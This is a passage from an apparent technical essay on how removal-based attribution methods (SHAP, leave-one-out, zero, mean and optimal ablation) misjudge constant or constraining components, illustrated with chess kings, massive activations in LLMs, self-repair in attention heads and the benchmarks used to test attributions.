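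A defender of SHAP could reply that these scores correctly describe how each fact moves the average charge. Membership isn't a null player, because it changes the average whichever fact is revealed first, but its two effects cancel. The size of the order is informative when nobody knows whether the customer is a member. On this view, the mistake is to read the scores as a list of what guaranteed the €1 charge. This defence of the formula is fair, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to know why they paid €1 and sees a zero next to "member".

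The criticism suggests changing the value function and keeping the Shapley formula:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the features in } S \text{ guarantee the decision} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Membership now scores 1 and the size of the order scores 0. This works in general because learning another feature can never destroy a guarantee, so a feature's effects can't cancel out. A feature gets a positive score if it is in some abductive explanation, because it then completes the guarantee in at least one ordering of the features, and zero otherwise. The drawback is that a set of features that settles the decision in 99% of cases counts for no more than a set that settles it in none.

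Biradar and colleagues instead calculate scores directly from the list of explanations, using one of three measures. The first counts the explanations that contain a feature. The second, the Deegan–Packel index, adds $1/|S|$ for each explanation $S$ that contains the feature. The third, based on the degree of responsibility, takes only the largest of these fractions. In the loan example, age scores 1, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ on these measures, and the credit score gets 1 on all three. In the example with the husband, each feature has a responsibility of $\tfrac13$ without the rule. With the rule, "husband" and "sales" have $\tfrac12$ each and marital status has 0.

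None of these changes settles what score the king should get. Suppose White can force mate with a king and rook against a bare king, and the decision is "White wins". If the analyst allows boards without White's king and doesn't count them as wins, White needs both pieces to guarantee the win, and each has a Shapley value of $\tfrac12$. The values are the same whether a kingless board counts as a loss or a draw, so the score depends less on $c$ than before. If the analyst allows only legal boards, the rook guarantees the win by itself, so it scores 1 and the king scores 0.

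## The same fault inside neural networks

Researchers also use removal to find out what the parts inside a neural network do. They disable a component, which is called ablation, and measure how much worse the network performs. A network can still run with a component missing, so the analyst always gets a number. But training adjusts the components to one another, and some produce nearly the same value on every input. The rest of the network can depend on that value, much as Stockfish's network depends on a king being on the board.

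### Massive activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Between layers, the model holds several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token. In the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, a typical activation has a magnitude of about 0.2. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations are thousands of times larger. A short text produces about 40,000 activations in one of these layers, and at most four of them are massive. In one example, the four were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477.

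These values always appear at the same two places in the list, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break. They also barely depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest value averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

To find out what the four values do, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual. They then measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain the model's predictions of the next token are. A perplexity of 5.47 means the predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 5.47 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

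| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five sets of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Four values set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Four values set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. These four activations are among the most important in the model if we measure importance by setting them to zero, but they have none if we measure it by replacing them with their means, as we would expect from the earlier proof about constant features.

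The values matter because of their effect on attention, the step in which each token collects information from the tokens before it. Each attention layer has several units, called heads, that do this in parallel. A head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Once the massive activations have appeared, most of the weight goes to the tokens that carry them. Call these tokens $C$, and let $p_i^k$ be the weight that token $k$ gives to token $i$ and $v_i$ the information that token $i$ supplies. What token $k$ receives is then

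$$\sum_{i \in C} p_i^k v_i + \sum_{i \notin C} p_i^k v_i$$

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the first sum is almost the same for every token and very similar across texts. It therefore works as a bias, a constant that the model adds to whatever else it computes. It also limits the second sum, because any weight on the tokens in $C$ is unavailable to the others. Setting the massive activations to zero presumably shifts that weight to the other tokens, which then contribute far more than they ever did in training.

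The same researchers also trained a small model, GPT-2, with an adjustable constant built into each attention head. It performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 but developed no massive activations. This suggests that massive activations form because standard attention has no simpler way to add a constant.

### The same test on other models

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. Some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text were:

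| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |

LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity was 8,977 here but infinite in the first study, perhaps because the set-up differed slightly. The infinity is therefore best read as a collapse, not an exact result. A model that guessed at random would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is 32,000 tokens for LLaMA-2-7B. Mistral-7B's 26 million is far worse, so the altered model must be giving extremely low probabilities to the tokens that actually come next, rather than merely lacking information.

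GPT-2 has massive activations too, yet setting them to zero hardly affects it. A component can therefore be huge and nearly constant without being indispensable. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to tell in advance which models would collapse. Models whose massive activations rise abruptly in the first layers, stay level and drop abruptly at the end tend to degrade more, with exceptions such as Gemma-7B.

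One advantage of setting the values to zero is that it reveals a difference between Mistral-7B and GPT-2. One network relies heavily on its constants and the other doesn't, but setting the values to their means gives almost the same result for both.

### Where the constants come from

Several studies from 2026 trace how massive activations arise. Each layer of a language model adds its output to the list of numbers it received, so a large value stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early layers add the huge values and a few late layers cancel them by adding nearly opposite values.

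They also trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. The most informative changes were to normalisation, the step that rescales a token's numbers before the next computation:

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra step after each block | 520 | 9.8 |
| Extra step, with input rescaling only for part of attention | 92 | 10.0 |
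| Each number squashed separately | 153 | 10.0 |

The models with much smaller activations predicted text just as well, so a model that never develops massive activations doesn't need them, even though removing them from a finished model may make it collapse.

The size of the values is also a poor guide to their importance. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues switched off weight decay, a standard training rule that pulls a network's parameters towards zero, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275 and perplexity got slightly worse. Like Shannon's 200 points for the king, the value has to be large enough to have its effect, but beyond that its exact size matters little.

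McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, confirmed in smaller models that weight decay controls this scale. They also compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random starting point. No two runs had any of their three largest activations in the same place. An attribution that singles out place 1415 in LLaMA2-7B is right about that model, but which place takes on this role seems to be a matter of chance.

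*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to one layer in each model, where normalisation and the feed-forward network (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) together amplify the first token. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the origin down to one number in the feed-forward network's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is number 894. In one example, it was about 8.8 for the first token, while every other number was below 2.

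To test this, Mao and colleagues fed the network random numbers. Massive activations appeared when the largest number was in place 894, but not when it was in the other places they tried. They dispute part of the explanation by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who treat one step of the network as leaving its input nearly unchanged. Mao and colleagues found this approximately true in only one of the six models they examined.

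These studies describe links in a chain. Setting input number 894 to zero should stop the massive activations from forming, so a leave-one-out test would probably attribute the same damage to that number as to the activations. Each link would get the full score, just as each of two attackers does when both are needed.

A milder intervention can even improve a model. Shi and colleagues masked the numbers entering attention that normalisation amplifies most, which weakened the pull of the first token without removing it. Without further training, their version of Qwen3-4B rose from 53.77% to 54.32% on a broad knowledge test. The gain is small, but it shows that a model failing when a component is removed isn't evidence that the component already has its best possible value.

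### Four kinds of ablation

The tests so far used two stand-ins, and two others are common. Each replaces a component's value with one that doesn't depend on the current input.

- Zero ablation sets the component to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation copies its value from another input, chosen at random. This is marginal removal, applied to a component instead of an input feature.
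- Optimal ablation sets it to whichever constant changes the model's output least on average.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the last of these. If $f(x)$ is the model's normal output, $f_a(x)$ its output with the component held at $a$, and $L$ a measure of how far apart two outputs are, the optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f_a(X),\, f(X))\bigr]$$

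There is no general formula for $a^*$. Li and Janson usually start from the mean and let a computer adjust the value in small steps.

A toy model shows how much the four methods' results can differ. Suppose the output is the square of a component's value, and $L$ is the squared difference between the normal and ablated outputs. The component is 2 on half the inputs and 4 on the rest, so the normal outputs are 4 and 16. Zero ablation makes every output 0, and the average loss is $(4^2 + 16^2)/2 = 136$. Mean ablation sets the component to 3 and the output to 9, for a loss of $(5^2 + 7^2)/2 = 37$. The optimal constant is about 3.16, which gives an output of 10 and a loss of 36. Resample ablation picks the right value half the time, and otherwise the output is off by 12, so the average loss is 72. The second row below is for a component that is always 4.

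| Component's value | Zero | Resample | Mean | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 4, equally often | 136 | 72 | 37 | 36 |
| Always 4 | 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation makes the constant component look nearly twice as important as the one that carries information, whereas the constant component has no importance under the other three methods.

Li and Janson explain such disagreements by separating two kinds of damage. In *deletion*, the model loses information about the input that the component held. In *spoofing*, the replacement inserts misleading information. It may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may contradict the other components and produce a combination that never occurred in training. A chessboard with no king is such a combination. In the toy model's first row, deletion accounts for 36 under every method, and zero ablation adds 100 by spoofing. In the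 second row, there is no information to delete, so spoofing accounts for all 256.

They also prove that optimal ablation never gives a larger loss than any other method whose replacement is independent of the input. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the component is held at $a$. By definition, no constant gives a smaller loss than $a^*$. A method that draws its replacement $A$ at random, independently of the input, has a loss equal to the average of $g(A)$, and an average can't be smaller than the smallest value:

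$$g(a^*) \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[g(A)\bigr]$$

Zero and mean ablation are the special cases where $A$ is constant. All of these methods delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above $g(a^*)$ to spoofing.

They measured this excess on a name-completion task, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They ablated each attention head and feed-forward block of the smallest GPT-2 in turn. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resample ablation and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. By their definition, about nine tenths of the loss from zero ablation was spoofing for a typical component.

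As a check, they compared the rankings with those from counterfactual ablation, which copies the component's value from a sentence that differs only in the names. This keeps the rest of the input consistent, but somebody has to design sentence pairs for every task. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

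Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing entirely, because any constant may give the model some information. Another weakness matters more for constraining elements. If a component is constant on the task under study but varies elsewhere, the optimal constant can fully replace it on that task. The bank's age check would again score zero if every applicant in the test was an adult.

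Li and Janson didn't test massive activations, but their result implies that these activations should score close to zero under optimal ablation. The loss from optimal ablation can't be greater than the loss from mean ablation, and replacing the massive activations with their means left the perplexity of LLaMA2-7B at 5.47.

The two studies, however, use different measures. Perplexity compares a model's predictions with the actual text, while Li and Janson compare the ablated model's predictions with the original model's. Perplexity could stay the same even if many individual predictions changed, provided that improvements in some offset declines in others. That seems unlikely on a large scale here, because accuracy on the questions also hardly changed and the values vary so little.

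So the same four numbers can count as indispensable or irrelevant, depending on which method the analyst chooses. The test with means is right for an engineer who wants to store the numbers as constants, while the test with zeros is right for one who plans to delete them to save memory.

### Self-repair

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. When researchers disable part of a language model, other parts often change in ways that make up for some of the loss. This is called self-repair. It resembles the case of two guards, either of which can prevent mate, except that the backup in a model is usually partial.

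Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured it on the same kind of name-completion task. Certain attention heads, the retrieval heads, find the right name earlier in the sentence and raise its logit, the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. Other heads, called copy-suppression heads, lower the logit of whatever name the model is about to predict. The researchers tracked the gap between the logits of the right name and the wrong one. They split the effect of disabling retrieval heads into

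$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is how much the disabled heads directly added to the gap, and $H$ is how much the gap shrinks when they are disabled. The release $R$ is how much suppression weakens because there is less to suppress. $B$ is the net change in all the other components, and $N$ corrects for the final normalisation step. With the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL disabled, $R$, $B$ and $N$ together restored 0.97 logits, including 0.32 from weaker suppression and 0.51 from other components.

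The balance changes with the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues compared models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data in the same order, after removing heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Restored | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The last column gives the removal score. In the smaller model it is slightly negative, so an analyst who looked only at the output would conclude that the heads were useless or even harmful. In the larger model, heads with the same direct contribution look important. One reason is that suppression is much stronger in the smaller model, at about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2, so more of it can disappear when the heads are removed.

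This matters in practice because companies often compress models by storing their parameters less precisely or deleting some of them. Compression that seems harmless in a small model may harm a large one. The measurements cover one narrow task and fairly old models, though Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in a second model family, OPT.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair isn't a reaction to damage at all. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact. In each model, just one or two neurons were responsible for a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Let $m$ be the midpoint between such a neuron's values on the two statements, and $\Delta$ its value on the other statement minus its value on the one under test. Setting the neuron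 to $v$ then amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the other statement.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Setting it to 5, roughly what mean ablation would do, is a dose of 0 for both. Setting it to zero is a dose of −5 for the true statement and +5 for the false one. So zero ablation pushes the model hard towards "false" in both cases instead of removing the neuron's signal.

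The dose also grows as the two values get closer together. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. If its values on two texts differed by one standard deviation, setting it to zero would be a dose of about 36 in one direction or the other. Ahmad and colleagues didn't apply their scale to massive activations, but it shows why setting a nearly constant component to zero is such an extreme test.

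They then measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict at each dose. Between −1 and 1, the results lay close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The first term is what $r$ contributes regardless of the neuron. If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, $r$ works against the neuron's signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. In Gemma-2-9B, one counterweight contributed −2.1 to the verdict in the normal model and +3.9 when the signal was reversed strongly enough. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 were counterweights, 16 reinforced the signal, and 13 showed no reliable slope.

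On this account, a counterweight opposes the neuron all along and simply has less to oppose when the neuron fails. The straight line is good evidence for this, since a backup that switched on only after a failure should produce a jump. But the study covers one task and a single answer word, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because they promote or suppress words related to truth. Other components could behave differently.

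The two studies agree about copy suppression, a restraint that loosens when its target weakens, but they are harder to compare on the rest. Gupta and colleagues count the change in the remaining components as backup, while Ahmad and colleagues would expect part of it to come from further counterweights. On the name task in the smallest GPT-2, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

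Either way, a retrieval head's removal score combines what the head adds with the suppression it triggers. A copy-suppression head's score is misleading in a different way. On this task it will usually be negative, because the name the model favours is the right one and suppressing it can only do harm. The head might be useful on sentences where the name the model favours early on is wrong, but a test without such sentences can't show that.

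### The knight head in Maia-3

The chess network Maia-3 provides an example of this mistake. Without searching ahead, it predicts the moves that human players of a given rating would choose. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) mentions earlier experiments on one attention head in the smallest version of the network, which has 5 million parameters. The first tests used knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once and so wins the queen. Removing the head lowered the fork's logit by 2.78 on average, while removing any other head in the same layer changed it by at most 0.14, so the head appeared to detect forks.

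The next test used forks by pawns, and removing the head changed their logit by only +0.10. The head was evidently concerned with knights and not with forks in general. Further tests covered other knight moves, divided into good and bad ones and into those that create a new threat and those that don't:

| Knight move | Change in its logit when the head is removed |
|---|---|
| Fork of king and queen | −2.78 |
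| Good, creates a threat | −0.67 |
| Good, quiet | −0.30 |
| Bad, creates a threat | +0.27 |
| Bad, quiet | +0.78 |

A positive change means that the head had been suppressing the move. It most strongly suppresses moves that are both bad and quiet, such as moving a knight off a strong central square for no reason. Removing the head made these moves much more likely.

An average would have hidden all this, because positive and negative changes cancel, as they can in relocation scores. With equal weights, the last four changes average only +0.02, although their average size is about 0.5.

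Calling the head a suppressor is partly a judgement about which moves matter. Its effect on royal forks is more than three times its effect on pointless moves. But these forks are rare, while a typical position offers several pointless knight moves, so suppression may well be the head's most frequent effect. The evidence comes from one small network at one skill setting, and the labels depend on hand-written rules for what makes a move good or quiet.

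An attention head that seems unimportant when a chess network imitates a beginner may matter much more when it imitates an expert. In a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters, Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. The rating is part of the network's input, so the parameters were the same throughout. For knight forks, two heads in the deeper layers had four to eight times as much effect at the highest rating as at the lowest. At the highest rating, they together accounted for 30% of the total effect of all heads.

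Litman also wanted to separate the two halves of a fork, the attack on the king and the attack on the queen. This required positions in which the knight attacks only the queen. The enemy king can't come off the board, so Litman moved it to the nearest safe square.

Restraints inside a chess network can also be too strong. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the computations of a network from the Leela Chess Zero project into simpler features, some of which represent the squares that the opponent's pieces defend. They tested a feature by subtracting its contribution, which is close to zero ablation. In one position, White could give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues trace the mate's low probability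 to features that overrate a defensive duty connected with the pawn on g2. Removing those features should make the mate more likely, so they would get a negative score for that move, which would be correct in this position.

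## How to check whether a repair works

The methods described so far give the same king different scores, so researchers need a way to tell which scores to trust. The usual tests don't resolve this, because they require many of the same choices as the methods being tested.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring parts one by one and records how quickly the output falls. The faster it falls, the better the method did. Sarpong and Commey also describe a version that keeps only the highest-scoring parts and checks how much of the output remains.

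The tester has to put something in place of the removed parts, just as the analyst did. In the example with a king, a rook and a pawn, the full board is worth 0.9. Removing the rook lowers the value by 0.3, and removing the king lowers it by $0.9 - c$, where $c$ is the value given to the board without its king. The test therefore favours methods that rank the king above the rook if $c$ is below 0.6, and methods that do the reverse if $c$ is above 0.6. A tester who values kingless boards at zero will tend to confirm the scores of an analyst who did the same.

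Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that this problem exists even for linear models. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by 1 and 5 and adds the results, and the inputs are 10 and 1. Setting each input to zero changes the output by 10 and 5, so the first input looks more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each input changes the output by 0.5 and 2.5 on average, so the second looks more important. Occlusion is among the methods that get the best possible result with zeros, but with noise the best methods score an input by how strongly the output responds to a small change in it. Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 methods on an image network, and the ranking again depended heavily on the stand-in.

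An insertion test works in the opposite direction, starting with a blank or scrambled input and restoring the top-scored parts first. Picard and colleagues found that its rankings were more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data.

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, rejected deletion tests as too similar to the way removal methods produce their scores. They used insertion tests on programs that play Atari games, but the stand-in still decided the result. These are the average scores for the Pac-Man program's estimate of its future reward, over 1,000 game states (higher is better):

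| Map | Test starts from a black screen | Test starts from random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each kind of occlusion did very well on one test and worse than a random map on the other. Grey may suit the second test because random pixels average to grey.

Tests on language models have a related problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that two attribution methods can cause the test to remove different amounts of information, and proposes a correction.

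Checking that the scores add up to the change in the output is no help either, because Shapley values always pass.

### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them remained, and much of the first network's drop came from the images being unfamiliar.

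The ROAR benchmark (RemOve And Retrain) removes the pixels that an attribution method scores highest from all the training and test images, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy counts in the method's favour. Several popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new network isn't the one the scores were supposed to explain. This limitation is serious for constraining elements, because a new network can learn to do without any part that never varies. ROAR would therefore treat the king's presence as unimportant. Language models show a similar difference, since a new model can do without massive activations but one already trained with them may not.

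Duplicates are a problem too, because accuracy may not fall until the last copy is removed. Hooker and colleagues deal with this by removing different fractions of the input and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

A good ROAR result may not mean that the scores contain information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because blurring makes the test remove pixels in blocks, which hide more of an object than scattered pixels do. Networks retrained on bird photographs with a random half of the pixels removed were right 71% of the time, compared with 28% when the removed pixels formed a random rectangle of the same area.

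### Experts and users

Another option is to compare a method's scores with human judgments. Puri and colleagues did this for SARFA, using the pieces that chess experts had marked as important. Huber and colleagues object that this measures agreement with human reasoning, which may differ from the program's. Experts may also leave out a king because its role is too obvious to mention. A method that correctly gave the king a high score would then do worse on the test.

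Explanations can also be judged by whether they help people, but standard benchmarks don't seem to predict this. In the 2026 audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, none of the benchmarks was positively associated with how clear reviewers found an explanation or how confident they felt. Reviewers tended to be less confident when an explanation concentrated the credit on a few features, even though many researchers assume such explanations are easier to understand.

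The Shapley values with a baseline of zero had the best deletion score of the eight versions, but the odds of a reviewer calling them clear were 43% below average. The clearest version drew a value for each missing feature separately from the data, which ignores relationships between features. The odds of a reviewer calling it clear were 52% above average, but its deletion score was worse. Conditional Shapley values raised the odds of higher confidence the most, by 58% compared with no explanation.

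The audit covered risk models that use tabular data, and its results may differ for images or chess. It is still good evidence that a benchmark result can't replace a study with users. A user study can't replace a benchmark either, because people can find an explanation clear when it is wrong about the model.

### Games with known answers

In games, the rules can supply an answer that doesn't depend on opinion. In *Check Mate*, Mücke and Pfahler collected 30 million chess positions, divided about equally between checkmate, check and no check. They trained a network to distinguish the three, and it classified 99.02% of 10,000 new positions correctly. For each position, they also made masks of the squares that explain the answer. The checkmate mask marks every piece whose removal would end the checkmate.

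On checkmates, the scores from two removal methods had a correlation of about 0.95 with the masks, while the other methods ranged from 0.47 to 0.72. But the masks are also made by removing one piece at a time, so this result largely follows from how they are made. If two pieces guard the same escape square, removing either one leaves the checkmate intact, and the mask omits both. A board without the mated king isn't checkmate, so the rule would seem to include the king in the mask, but Mücke and Pfahler don't mention it in their list of the kinds of piece that are essential.

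The distance measure also matters. Euclidean distance is sensitive to the size of the scores, and by this measure the scores from the removal methods were much further from the checkmate masks than those from Integrated Gradients, a method based on the network's sensitivity to small changes.

One of Mücke and Pfahler's examples shows constraining elements getting too little credit. A black queen gives checkmate to a white king on h3. A black pawn guards the escape square g3, and White's own pawn occupies g2. Four sensitivity-based methods highlighted the king and queen but gave the pawns low scores. The fault could lie with the methods or with the network, which may have learned to detect a queen near a king. Mücke and Pfahler suggest replacing the network with a program that applies the rules exactly, which would remove this doubt.

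Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, tested attribution methods on Breakthrough, a game in which players try to get a pawn-like piece to the far side of the board. Breakthrough has no king, so removing a piece usually leaves a valid position. For each method, Pálsson took 10,000 positions, removed the piece the method ranked highest, and had a program play on. In the positions that looked best for the player to move, that player normally won 90% of games. Removing the piece occlusion ranked highest cut this to 50%, the largest drop, though several other methods came within about a percentage point.

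A second test measured how highly each method had scored the eventual game-winning piece four half-moves earlier. Occlusion now did worst, and LIME and sampled Shapley values did best. Because this test removes nothing, it avoids the bias towards removal, but it favours pieces that act over pieces that restrict others. In one of Pálsson's positions, a white piece on a4 ties down two black pieces while another on d4 is ready to break through. If the piece on d4 wins the game, the score given to the one on a4 doesn't count.

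Pálsson trained versions of Stockfish's chess network without examples of a particular concept, such as one side having an extra queen, and measured how much weaker they played. This gave an independent measure of importance for six concepts. Pálsson compared it with probing, which trains a small model to detect a concept from the network's internal values. Probing accuracy correlated with importance at only about 0.7. The best alternative, the fall in accuracy when training omitted the concept, reached 0.92. Playing strength is a convincing measure, but like ROAR, it requires a different network. It also can't be used to measure the king's importance, because every chess game has kings.

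Pálsson also calculated Shapley values for the concepts in Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation. King safety scored 0.086 for that evaluation but only 0.019 for the neural network. The network may still use other information about the king, because the score covers only the hand-written definition of king safety, and all of the older concepts together explained only about half of the variation in the network's evaluations.

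The dissertation's Sudoku study is about a different problem, finding the solution that is easiest for a person to follow. For one grid with ten empty squares, the estimated effort ranged from 33 to 342 depending on the steps chosen. All of these solutions are correct, so the study can't be used to tell which attributions are right.

### A proposed test set

A test for constraining elements could use functions small enough that the tester knows the output for every combination of parts. This test is a proposal, not an established benchmark. A sound method should give different results for parts with different roles, and its results shouldn't change when the tester changes an arbitrary value such as $c$.

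In every case, a board without White's king is worth $c$. With the king present, the output is 0 except as follows:

- **Any square:** the output is 1 if a rook is present, wherever the king stands.
- **One square:** the output is 1 if the rook is present and the king is on its actual square.
- **Two guards:** the output is 1 if at least one guard is present.
- **Two attackers:** the output is 1 only if both attackers are present.

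Each case also includes an idle piece that never affects the output. Relocation moves a guard or attacker to squares where it can't do its job. The methods would return these scores:

| Part | What a sound method should return | Leave-one-out | Shapley, king fixed | Relocation | King first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King, any square | Required by the rules; square scores 0 | $1-c$ | no score | 0 | $-c$ |
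| King, one square | Required by the rules; square scores 1 | $1-c$ | no score | 1 | $-c$ |
| Each guard | Positive score, marked as a duplicate | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Each attacker | Positive score, marked as needing the other | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Idle piece | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No method passes every row. Only relocation distinguishes the two kings, but it gives a guard the same score as an idle piece. The two Shapley methods give the guards credit but don't distinguish them from attackers. A combination would do better, with relocation for the king's square, Shapley values for the other pieces, and an interaction term for each pair to separate guards from attackers. The analyst would still have to add the fact that the king is required, which comes from the rules.

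Harder cases would expose weaknesses in this combination. The test set should include both earlier examples with three guards, because the interaction on the full board misses the duplication in one and the average over coalitions misses it in the other. A case where the king and a rook guard the same square would also be useful. In that case, relocation gives the king 0, whereas a Shapley calculation that treats the king's square as a player gives the king and rook $\tfrac12$ each.

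The next step would be to test the repair on real endgames. Programmers have worked out the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, so the tester wouldn't need an engine's estimate. With White to move, a king and rook beat a bare king wherever White's king legally stands, so that king's square should score 0. A white king on e6 with a pawn on e5 wins against a black king on e8, but with White's king on e4 the game is a draw. If a draw counts as half a win, e6 should score 0.5 compared with e4. To find duplicate guards, a program could search for positions that Black still draws if either one of two pieces is removed, but loses if both are.

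The tester should run each method on the exact results first, then on a neural network trained to predict them. If a method fails on the exact results, the fault is in the method. If it fails only on the network, the network may have learned something other than the rules, and the method's scores could accurately describe what the network learned.
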